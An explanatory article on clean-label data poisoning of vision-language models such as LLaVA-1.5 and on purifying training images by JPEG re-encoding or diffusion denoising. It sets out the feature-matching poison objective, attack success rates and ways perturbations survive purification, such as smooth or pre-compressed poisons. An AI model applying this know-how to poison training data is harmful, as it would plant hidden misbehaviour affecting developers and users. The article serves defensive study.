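# JPEG compression and diffusion denoising of training images before vision-language fine-tuning

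## How invisible pixel changes poison a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained VLM on pictures paired with instructions and good answers, and many of those pictures come from the web or from crowdworkers. Anyone who can get a picture into the collection can attempt data poisoning, which means planting training examples that make the finished model misbehave in a chosen way. In the attacks discussed here, the planted picture looks ordinary and its caption is true. The attacker causes the misbehavior by changing the picture's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice.

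One defence, purification, alters every training image before fine-tuning. The defender either re-saves each image as a JPEG, or adds random noise to it and removes the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures). Neither method requires finding the poisoned images first. Whether purification works depends on where in the model the poison acts.

### The model and its fine-tuning

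Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors. A small network, the connector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and produces an answer. For an image $x$ and a question $q$:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(P(F(x)),\, q\big)$$

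where $F$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector and $L$ the language model. The pixels themselves never reach $L$. All it has to go on is $F(x)$, after conversion.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, a model built on this plan with a publicly available encoder (CLIP) and a single linear layer as the connector. The main poisoning experiments use its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer connector and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

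Visual instruction tuning fine-tunes a VLM on images paired with instructions and reference answers. For LLaVA it had two stages. The first trained only the connector, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. The training loss is computed only on the words of the answer, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the next word of the reference answer, given the image and the instruction. The encoder's weights stay frozen in both stages, so an image produces the same feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. A poisoner with a copy of the encoder can therefore compute in advance the feature vectors that will be used in training.

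LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP freeze the vision encoder, while InternVL and Qwen-VL train it along with the rest of the model, according to *CoVFT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper found that, under LLaVA's training set-up, existing methods of training the encoder rarely gave a consistent improvement over freezing it. Qwen3-VL's developers froze the encoder only in a first alignment stage and then trained everything (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), but people who fine-tune the finished model may still freeze it. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) did so with the 8B and 32B versions because unfreezing brought no meaningful gain, and *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reports average accuracies of 68.6% with the encoder frozen throughout and 68.2% with it frozen in only one of three stages. One exception is *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which reports large gains from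 training the encoder of an embedding model, but a frozen encoder remains a realistic setting for fine-tuning.

### A true caption on an altered photo

A clean-label poison is a training example whose image and text appear to match, but whose image contains invisible pixel changes that mislead the model. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for image classifiers, and *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to VLMs.

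Suppose the attacker wants photos of concept A to draw answers about concept B. In one of the Shadowcast tasks, A is Donald Trump and B is Joe Biden. The attacker takes an ordinary photo of B, $x_B$, and an ordinary photo of A, $x_A$, and looks for a poison image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p} \; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_A) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_B \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

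The first expression is the distance between the encoder's output for the poison and its output for the photo of A. The constraint keeps each pixel of the poison close to the matching pixel in the photo of B. The resulting image looks like B to a person, but the encoder produces roughly the feature vectors of A. Its caption describes the photo truthfully and names B.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Xu and colleagues set it to 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, used the same budget for a different VLM poison and measured a root-mean-square change of 0.019, or about five steps.

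Small pixel changes can shift an image from one concept to another partly because an image contains so many values. A 336 by 336 pixel image with three colour channels has 338,688 of them. To a first approximation, the encoder's output in a given direction moves by the sum of all the pixel changes, each multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that pixel. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose the sign of each change so that all the terms add up, whereas with random signs most of them cancel. If all the sensitivities were equal, the coordinated change would move the output about 580 times (the square root of 338,688) as far as a typical random change of the same size. Real encoders are not linear, so this figure only illustrates the scale, but a control experiment by Jian and Yang is consistent with this explanation. When they replaced their optimised perturbations with random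 ones under the same budget, the poisons succeeded on 0% to 2.5% of test images, compared with 0% to 1% with no perturbation.

Image models are also sensitive to patterns that people do not use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial perturbations to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right label well but break under small changes and mean nothing to a human viewer. These features may not explain every perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use them from others that exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. A VLM inherits both weaknesses from its encoder, and Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, count this inheritance among the main reasons multimodal models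 are vulnerable.

### Why training ties A to B's text

During fine-tuning, the poison contributes one more term to the loss:

$$-\log p\big(t_B \mid P(F(x_p)),\, q\big)$$

where $t_B$ is the truthful text about B. Training lowers this term by raising the probability of $t_B$ given the vectors $F(x_p)$. But $F(x_p)$ lies close to $F(x_A)$, so training also raises the probability of B's text given the vectors of A. After fine-tuning, a user uploads a new, unaltered photo of A. The frozen encoder returns vectors from the same neighbourhood, and the language model answers with B. Real photos of B have their own region of feature space, and their captions go on teaching the correct answer there.

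The user's photo has no perturbation, and the question is ordinary. The attacker needs the vision encoder but no other part of the VLM, and encoders such as CLIP are public. An exact copy isn't strictly necessary, because poisons that Xu and colleagues made with the encoders of two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, generally still worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well.

Earlier experiments on classifiers show most clearly how much the attack depends on the frozen encoder. Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer of a network except the last and trained it to tell dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 trials, they used a different target photo and added a single poison to the training set. The network misclassified the target every time, while its overall test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. They acknowledge that this was an easy case for the attacker, because the last layer had more adjustable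 weights than there were training images and could therefore fit any single example. When they trained all the layers of a different, smaller network, one poison barely moved the decision boundary. Instead, the early layers changed until the poison's features were again close to those of its own class. Even with 50 poisons, success rates reached 60% at most.

### How well it works without a defence

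Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 for one pass over 3,500 clean image-description pairs mixed with 5 to 200 poisons. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to fixed weights. They tested each model on 200 new photos of concept A.

The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the trained model gives the answer the poisoner wanted. For the two tasks with a simple label, Xu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it mentioned B, the poisoner's label, and not A, the true one. With 30 poisoned samples, under 1% of the data, the rate was above 60%. With 50, about 1.4%, it was above 95% for the Trump and Biden task and above 80% for the task of making the model mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light.

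In two further tasks, the attacker tried to make the model give a misleading description instead of a wrong name, for example that a burger and fries are healthy food. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo classified whether each answer matched the attacker's description, and it agreed with human raters 99% of the time. Attack success rates need a baseline because a model can give the attacker's answer without being poisoned. After training on clean data alone, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for about half of the test images when asked whether playing video games was good for children's physical health. A 50% rate on that task would therefore not indicate poisoning, though it would be a strong sign of it in the Trump and Biden task.

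Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs the attacker is not targeting. Jian and Yang measured it on held-out photos of B. Xu and colleagues used two general question-answering benchmarks, VizWiz and GQA, on which the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one. A developer who checks only such benchmarks will miss the attack.

Evaluating purification also requires measuring its clean cost. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, define this as accuracy on unattacked images without the defence minus accuracy on them with it. A defence that brings attack success to zero by blurring every image beyond recognition would have a very high clean cost.

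The Shadowcast figures may not hold for larger datasets, because the clean dataset was small. LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning set has 665,000 examples, and 1.4% of that would be about 9,500 poisons. The experiments used only one dataset size, so they don't show whether the share of poisons matters or their absolute number. The type of training also matters. Jian and Yang tried poisons of the Shadowcast type in preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. On Qwen3-VL-2B these poisons succeeded on 12.5%, 1.8% and 2.2% of test images in three tasks. The attack they designed for preference tuning, which chooses perturbations by their effect on the training gradient, reached 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0% with the same number of poisons. Matching features is therefore one of several ways to make a clean-label poison. Both attacks change pixel values by the same few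 steps, and a purifier is designed to disrupt changes of that size.

### The premise of purification

Purification assumes that the attack depends on pixel detail that the visible content does not need. The rewriting step $T$ must bring the poison's features $F(T(x_p))$ back near those of an ordinary photo of B, and it must leave clean images good enough to learn from. If it does both, the poison becomes a normal photo of B with a true caption, which is a good training example. The defender loses no data and does not have to change the training procedure. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) made this case for image classifiers by denoising the entire training set before training.

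*DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that poisoned features do move back towards clean ones in a VLM. In its method, the owner of private photos poisons them with perturbations of at most 8/255 so that nobody can fine-tune a VLM to recognise the person in them. In two-dimensional plots of the model's features, the perturbed photos sat apart from the clean ones. JPEG compression at quality 50 narrowed the gap without closing it. DiffPure, the standard diffusion method, which adds noise up to a fixed level and then denoises, brought the two groups closer to overlapping. Such plots distort distances, so they indicate which way the features moved but not how far.

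Either condition can fail. Lin and colleagues point out that on a web page or a photo full of writing, a few small strokes of text may decide the answer, and a purifier can destroy them along with the perturbation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features help a model predict correctly, purification may also remove useful information by stripping out those features, even where the picture looks unchanged. A perturbation can also survive purification. Xu and colleagues found that theirs stayed effective on three of four tasks after JPEG compression, and an attacker can also create a hardened poison, optimised in advance to survive a known transformation.

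Some poisons don't rely on invisible pixel changes. In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker adds a visible trigger to the training images and teaches the model to respond to it. BadNet, one of the attacks included in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), places a noise patch of 30 by 30 pixels in the upper left of the image. A trigger can also be an ordinary object or a colour of clothing, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes. Purifiers are designed to keep visible content, which includes these triggers. An attacker can also pair an untouched photo of A with a caption about B. The pixels then contain nothing hidden to remove, but a person who compares the photo with its caption can catch the mismatch.

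## What JPEG re-encoding does to a perturbation

JPEG is lossy, so a decoded photo differs slightly from the original. The encoder describes each small square of the photo as a mix of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, with coarser rounding for finer patterns. A perturbation that is small compared with the rounding often disappears. How much of a perturbation remains depends on which patterns carry it and how strong those patterns were in the clean photo.

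### Colour conversion and subsampling

The encoder first replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y &= 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B \\
C_b &= 128 - 0.169R - 0.331G + 0.5B \\
C_r &= 128 + 0.5R - 0.419G - 0.081B
\end{aligned}
$$

A perturbation that raises all three colour values of a pixel by 8 raises Y by 8 and leaves Cb and Cr unchanged, because the weights for Y add up to 1 and those for Cb and Cr each add up to 0.

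Most encoders then store colour at a lower resolution, since people see fine differences in colour less well than in brightness. By default, libjpeg-turbo, a widely used open-source JPEG library, keeps one Cb and one Cr value for every 2 by 2 square of pixels (set in *jcparam.c*). This step mostly averages out a colour perturbation that flips sign from one pixel to the next.

Subsampling does not change the brightness channel (Y), which carries the largest share of a typical perturbation. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020), Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues perturbed 5,000 photos to fool three image classifiers. The change in Y was about one and a half times the change in either colour channel, Cb or Cr, and was the largest of the three on every photo. Independent random changes to red, green and blue would have changed all three channels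 by nearly equal amounts. They attribute the difference to classifiers relying more on shape and texture, which Y carries, than on colour.

### Blocks and wave patterns

Next the encoder subtracts 128 from every value, so that the values centre on zero, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then turns the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients, which are the strengths of 64 fixed patterns. ITU's *Recommendation T.81* (1992), the text of the JPEG standard, defines the coefficient for horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$ as

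$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\, C(u)\, C(v) \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} s(x,y) \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the value at position $(x,y)$, $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and $C$ is 1 for every other frequency. $F(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average. As $u$ grows, the pattern varies faster from left to right, repeating every $16/u$ pixels, and at $u = 7$ it changes sign at every pixel.

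Apart from tiny arithmetic errors, the transform loses no information. It also preserves the size of a change, in that the squares of the 64 pixel changes have the same sum as the squares of the 64 coefficient changes.

### Division and rounding

Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by its own entry $Q$ in a quantisation table and stores the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by $Q$ again, so it can only recover a multiple of $Q$:

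$$\hat{F} = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F}{Q}\right)$$

The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To display the image, the decoder unpacks them, multiplies them by the table, inverts the DCT, adds 128, limits the results to between 0 and 255, enlarges the colour channels and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

The JPEG standard's annex, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), contains one example quantisation table for brightness and one for colour, both based on experiments on what people can see. The standard doesn't require any particular tables. The steps in the brightness table range from 10 to 121 and mostly increase with frequency. According to the annex, halving every step usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the source.

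The familiar quality setting is a convention of the software. libjpeg-turbo takes the example tables and scales each entry $B$ according to the quality $q$:

$$
S = \begin{cases} 5000/q & \text{if } q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & \text{if } q \ge 50 \end{cases}
\qquad
Q = \left\lfloor \frac{S \cdot B + 50}{100} \right\rfloor
$$

Here $S$ is a percentage, rounded down to a whole number, and the library keeps $Q$ between 1 and 255. Quality 50 uses the example tables unchanged, the default quality of 75 roughly halves them, and quality 10 multiplies them by five. A program with different tables can remove more or less detail at the same quality number.

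| Coefficient | Step at quality 75 | Step at quality 50 | Step at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, block average (0,0) | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| Brightness, broadest horizontal wave (1,0) | 6 | 11 | 55 |
| Brightness, middle frequency (3,3) | 15 | 29 | 145 |
| Brightness, finest pattern (7,7) | 50 | 99 | 255 |
| Colour, block average (0,0) | 9 | 17 | 85 |
| Colour, finest pattern (7,7) | 50 | 99 | 255 |

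At quality 10, the limit of 255 cuts off 36 of the 64 brightness steps, the largest of which would otherwise be 605.

JPEG's quantization steps are based on the limits of human vision, so it discards much the same kind of change that a poisoner wants to hide. The overlap isn't exact, because the perturbation budget limits how much each pixel can change, while JPEG rounds the strength of each frequency pattern across a block of pixels.

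### A budget of 8 inside one block

If every pixel in a flat grey block whose clean coefficients are all zero changes by the full budget of 8 grey levels, up or down, the norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is $8 \times \sqrt{64} = 64$, the most that the budget allows. The changes to the block's 64 coefficients have the same norm, but it can be distributed among them in different ways.

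If the change spreads evenly across the coefficients, each moves by 8. A perturbation with random signs comes close to this, with a root-mean-square change of 8 per coefficient. A change of 8 rounds to zero wherever the step is larger than 16, which is true of 43 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 75, 53 at quality 50, and all 64 at quality 10. The coefficients where it doesn't round to zero are at low frequencies. At quality 50, eight of these have steps of 10 to 14, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a full step.

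If all 64 pixels in a block become 8 levels brighter, the block's average coefficient rises by 64 and the others don't change. This is exactly four steps of 16 at quality 50 and eight steps of 8 at quality 75, so the decoder restores the whole change at both settings. At quality 10 it is 0.8 of a step, which rounds up to a full step and makes the decoded block 10 levels brighter instead of 8.

A uniform shift in one block gives the vision encoder little information, but a perturbation can shift neighbouring blocks by different amounts. JPEG also uses small quantization steps for the broad patterns within a block, so smooth perturbations survive re-encoding much better than grainy ones.

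A fine pattern can also survive if the attacker uses all the change allowed in a block to create it. With changes of at most 8 levels per pixel, the finest brightness coefficient can move by about 52.5. This is more than half a quantization step at quality 75 and just over half a step at quality 50, but far less than half a step at quality 10. *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a method for protecting photos from AI editing, is designed on the same principle: a perturbation must change the stored numbers by at least 1 to survive JPEG.

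### When rounding enlarges a change

Real photos are rarely flat grey, and the result of rounding depends on where the clean coefficient lies between two multiples of the step. Let $r$ be the distance from the clean coefficient to the nearest multiple of $Q$. Lin and colleagues give the condition under which a change $d$ is certain to vanish:

$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - |r|$$

Suppose the step is 24. If the clean coefficient is 0, any change smaller than 12 disappears. If the clean coefficient is 11, it rounds to 0, but adding 2 brings it to 13, which rounds to 24. The decoded coefficients then differ by 24 instead of 2.

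Within the same photo, rounding erases some small changes to coefficients and enlarges others to a full quantization step. If the clean coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of the step $Q$, a change $d$ with $|d| < Q$ becomes a full step with probability $|d|/Q$ and otherwise disappears. For example, with a step of 24, a change of 2 disappears with probability 11/12 and becomes 24 with probability 1/12, so the average change is still 2.

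To the extent that the shift in the encoder's output is a sum of many small changes, this kind of rounding adds noise to the sum without lowering its expected value. JPEG reliably erases a perturbation only where the clean coefficients cluster near a multiple of the quantization step. In an ordinary photo, these are mostly the coefficients for fine patterns in smooth areas such as sky or skin, which are close to zero. The coefficients in grass, hair or print are larger and more varied, so more of the perturbation can survive there.

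### Where real perturbations put their energy

Attacks designed without JPEG in mind tend to use high frequencies, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which describes a way to protect photos from deepfake generators, attributes this to the optimisation, because the gradients with respect to the pixels are largest in the high-frequency bands. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise concludes that compression helped image classifiers mainly by suppressing high frequencies. JPEG's rounding step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker needs a differentiable substitute to optimise through it.

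In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared 50 photos, poisoned to disrupt the training of an image generator, with their clean originals. Before compression, a histogram of the pixel changes had one positive and one negative peak, because the attack is stronger when it changes every pixel as much as its budget allows. After JPEG compression at quality 25, the histogram had a single bell-shaped peak around zero. Styborski and colleagues conclude that random compression error had replaced the optimised signal. But a histogram doesn't record where in the photo each change occurs, so a weak, coordinated remnant of the perturbation could still be present.

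### Compressing before or after the resize

JPEG compresses the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels at the file's resolution, but the vision encoder receives the image after it has been resized, to 336 by 336 pixels in LLaVA-1.5. If the file is larger than that, which patterns JPEG can affect depends on whether the image is compressed before or after resizing.

Suppose the file is 1,344 pixels wide, four times the encoder's input. The finest pattern the encoder can receive repeats every 2 of its pixels, or every 8 pixels in the file. Within a JPEG block, this is the horizontal pattern with $u = 2$, whose step at quality 50 is 10, the smallest in the table. If the defender resizes before compressing, the same pattern falls mainly on $u = 7$, where the step is 61. Compressing the large file mainly removes detail that the resize would have removed anyway, and the resize then averages out part of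 the rounding error.

A defender who wants JPEG to change what the encoder receives should therefore compress at or near the encoder's input size. But the coarse quantization steps then also degrade small print and other fine detail that the model needs. Xu and colleagues compressed every training example before training began. When compression is done at that stage, how much it cleans the images depends on the size of the files.

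Shrinking an image before compression lets JPEG affect coarser patterns. Lin and colleagues imitated what a website might do to a product photo by halving its width and height, compressing it at quality 75 and enlarging it again. Halving removes the finest patterns, and each JPEG block then covers 16 by 16 of the original pixels. Smooth, low-frequency perturbations of up to 64 grey levels made a VLM choose the wrong product on 41 of 60 test pages without this processing and on 2 with it. The test doesn't separate the effect of shrinking from that of compression, but it shows that an attacker can't rely on smooth patterns alone. Perturbations optimised to survive such processing still succeeded on 31 pages.

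### Files that are already JPEGs

Training images have often already been JPEG-compressed before a defender compresses them. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, observed that virtually every image classification dataset consists of JPEG files. The added effect of a second compression depends on whether the poisoner altered the photo before or after the first.

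In the defender's best case, the poisoner perturbs a JPEG photo and saves the result in a lossless format such as PNG. The clean photo's coefficients lie almost exactly on multiples of the quantization steps from the first compression. If the defender compresses again with the same quantization table and block borders, rounding removes nearly every coefficient change smaller than half a step, in textured areas as well as smooth ones.

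Re-encoding a photo at a different quality from the one it was first saved at can remove a perturbation less well, even if the new quality is lower. In a photo first saved at quality 75, the average coefficients of the brightness blocks are multiples of 8. At quality 50 the step is 16, so odd multiples of 8 lie exactly halfway between two steps, and a tiny change determines whether they round up or down.

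Compression removes much less of the perturbation if the poisoner, or the website hosting the image, saved the image as a JPEG after it was perturbed. The poisoned image's coefficients are then already multiples of the quantization steps. Compressing it again with the same table and block borders returns almost the same image, with small errors from rounding pixels to whole numbers and resampling the colour channels. Most of the perturbation that survived the first compression therefore survives the second, and re-saving at the default quality of 75 is nearly useless against a poison already saved at quality 75. The defender has to choose coarser steps or move the block borders, for example by cropping a few pixels from the top and left edges.

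### How well the rounding predicts robustness

Lin and colleagues tested whether their condition predicts when JPEG stops an attack. For each attacked image, they calculated the share of brightness coefficients that should return to their clean values at qualities 20, 50 and 75, and compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the compressed image. The images were inputs to an already trained model, not training data.

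The link was positive but weak. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.19 for photos containing text (95% interval 0.11 to 0.27) and 0.26 for web-shop pages (0.13 to 0.38), on a scale where 1 means the two quantities always rise together and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The squared correlations correspond to about 4% and 7% of the variation in the ranks.

One plausible reason is that the calculation gives every coefficient equal weight, but a vision encoder is more sensitive to some patterns than others. The calculation also leaves out the colour channels and treats a change that rounding has enlarged the same as one that survives at its original size. Most coefficients in a poisoned photo could return to their clean values while the few that affect the encoder's output stay altered. Counting erased coefficients is therefore a poor substitute for fine-tuning a model on the compressed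 images and measuring the attack success rate.

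## What adding noise and denoising does to a perturbation

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the photo, usually much stronger than the perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to estimate the photo without the noise. The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but not across a whole image at the size a VLM takes in. How much of the perturbation remains therefore depends mainly on what the diffusion model has learned about natural images, whereas JPEG applies the same rounding rule to every photo.

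### The forward step

Diffusion models take pixel values on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). On this scale, the usual budget of 8 grey levels is 0.063. The forward step shrinks the image $x$ slightly and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, with a separate random draw for every pixel value:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets $\alpha_t$, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ undoes the shrinking:

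$$\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} = x + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

A timestep and a standard deviation $\sigma$ are therefore two ways to state the same noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to find the timestep that matches a chosen $\sigma$. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 here is about 13 grey levels, or 0.05 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

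### One denoising step or many

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to clean images at random timesteps and adjust a network until it predicts that noise well. If $\varepsilon_\phi$ is the network's prediction, rearranging the forward formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\phi(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

One-shot denoising stops after one estimate. Many-step denoising uses the estimate only to move to a slightly lower noise level, usually adds a little fresh noise, and predicts again until $t$ reaches 0.

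A denoiser is trained to minimise squared error, so its best one-shot estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise. This average is blurred wherever several different details would fit. Repeated sampling instead produces one of those details sharply, whether or not it was in the original image.

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step than on images denoised in many. They suggest that the first noisy image holds all the remaining information about the original, and that each new round of noise can only destroy some of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over many steps. The difference between a few steps and many may be small. When Lin and colleagues attacked web-shop pages, their VLM chose the right product on 88.3% of them after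 purification with 200 network evaluations and on 87.5% with four.

### DiffPure and its noise level

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure to protect trained classifiers. It needs only an image and one number, the noise level $t^*$:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and compute $x_{t^*}$ directly with the forward formula.
2. Denoise in many steps from $t^*$ down to 0, adding fresh noise along the way.
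3. Use the result in place of the original image.

For training data, Hong and colleagues choose a noise level $\sigma$, look up the matching timestep and run every image through an off-the-shelf diffusion model. One pass is enough in practice, although their formal certificate requires many purified copies of the dataset and a model trained on each. At test time, a defender can purify a photo several times and take the model's most common answer, but a training set purified once contains only one random draw for each image.

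Nie and colleagues express $t^*$ as a fraction of the full noising process. They used 0.1 for most tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photos, 0.15 for ImageNet's larger photos, and 0.4 or 0.5 for celebrity portraits. *LightPure* (2024) gives 7.5% to 15% as the usual range.

If $t^*$ is too low, part of the perturbation can remain in the purified image, as *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) points out. If it is too high, too little of the original remains to guide the denoising, and the diffusion model changes the content. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one example in which a classifier correctly recognised a dog after purification from step 60 out of 1,000. After purification from step 100, the classifier labelled it a frog, although the two purified images looked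 much the same. For a different image, step 100 was too low to remove the attack.

No single value of $t^*$ is best against every attack. As Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. It peaked at a $t^*$ of 0.075, 0.1 or 0.15, depending on the attack.

Their theory covers both sides of this trade-off, but it does not help much in choosing a number. One theorem shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases. Another bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\sigma$ for the noise level, the bound is

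$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert + \sigma C + \gamma C_s$$

where $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, $C_s$ depends on the network, and $C$ is at least $\sqrt{2d}$ for an image with $d$ values. For a 336 by 336 image at $t^* = 0.15$, the second term alone is at least 427, while a perturbation that uses the full budget has a norm of about 37. The first term doesn't shrink at any noise level, so this bound describes the damage that noise can do and not the removal of the perturbation.

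### Why noise alone does not hide the poison

Suppose an observer has both the clean image and the poisoned one, receives a noisy copy of one of them, and must work out which it came from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence the noisy copy provides on average. For Gaussian noise it has a simple form:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When the divergence $D$ is near 0, the observer can only guess. Suppose a perturbation changes every value by the full 0.063, and $\sigma = 0.1$. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values, so $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ is about 12.1 and $D$ is about 605. A 336 by 336 image has about 110 times as many values, and each adds the same amount to $D$, so $D$ is about 66,700.

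The change to a single pixel value is only 0.63 standard deviations of the noise, which is easy to miss. But an observer who knows $\delta$ can add up all the values, weighting each by its expected change, so that the noise mostly cancels and the perturbation accumulates. The totals for the clean and poisoned images then differ by 35 standard deviations of the summed noise at 32 by 32 pixels, and by 365 at 336 by 336.

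With the usual linear noise schedule, $\alpha = \exp(-0.1t - 9.95t^2)$, stronger noise changes the figures as follows:

| Timestep (fraction) | $\sigma$ | Noise in grey levels | $D$ at 32 × 32 | $D$ at 336 × 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 0.10 | 13 | 605 | 66,700 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 43 | 52 | 5,760 |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 66 | 22 | 2,470 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 92 | 12 | 1,280 |
| 0.40 | 2.03 | 259 | 1.5 | 162 |

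Bringing $D$ down to 1 at 336 by 336 would require a $\sigma$ of about 26, which is 26 times the difference between mid-grey and white and would leave nothing of the photo. Real perturbations don't use the whole budget at every pixel. Jian and Yang measured a root-mean-square change of about five levels. At that size, the figures in the table fall to a little over a third of their values, but the conclusion is the same.

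The example is a worst case, because no purifier has the clean image and the perturbation to compare. Nie and colleagues' theorem is about collections of images, where the divergence can be much smaller than for a single known pair. But like the informed observer, the vision encoder adds up many small changes that the attacker has aligned. If the denoiser doesn't remove them, the poison can still work.

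### What the denoiser keeps

A simplified denoiser shows which changes are likely to survive. Treat the image as a mix of patterns, as JPEG does, and suppose that the strength of a pattern varies across natural images with standard deviation $s$. If both the strengths and the noise are Gaussian, the best estimate multiplies any departure from the pattern's average strength by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

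At $\sigma = 0.5$, denoising keeps 94% of the departure from the average in a broad pattern of light and dark with $s = 2$, and the same share of any perturbation in that pattern. For a fine pattern with $s = 0.05$, it keeps 1%. Real diffusion models can also use context, keeping a sharp edge where the surroundings make one likely and smoothing out the same pattern in a clear sky. They still preserve changes that resemble ordinary image content and remove those that resemble noise.

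Smooth perturbations should therefore survive best, and Lin and colleagues' measurements support this. After their four-step purifier, a median of 91% of a smooth perturbation's energy (the sum of squared changes) remained in the attacked product photo. Even at a fixed noise level of 0.4, 62% remained. Yet the VLM chose the right product on most of the attacked pages, so purification can stop an attack without removing most of the perturbation. The part it removes or alters may be the part the encoder was most sensitive to.

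According to Nie and colleagues, DiffPure also cannot handle colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that DiffPure turns adversarial perturbations into something close to Gaussian noise, which can itself lower a VLM's performance. On a general benchmark, plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered InternVL2-8B's score from 59.9 to 54.4 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 33.0 to 31.3. They addressed this by fine-tuning the vision encoder on noisy images, which a defender who keeps the encoder frozen cannot do.

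### Setting the noise by image or by region

A fixed noise level adds as much noise to a clean photo as to a poisoned one. Several purifiers try to avoid this by estimating from the input how much noise to add, or where to add it.

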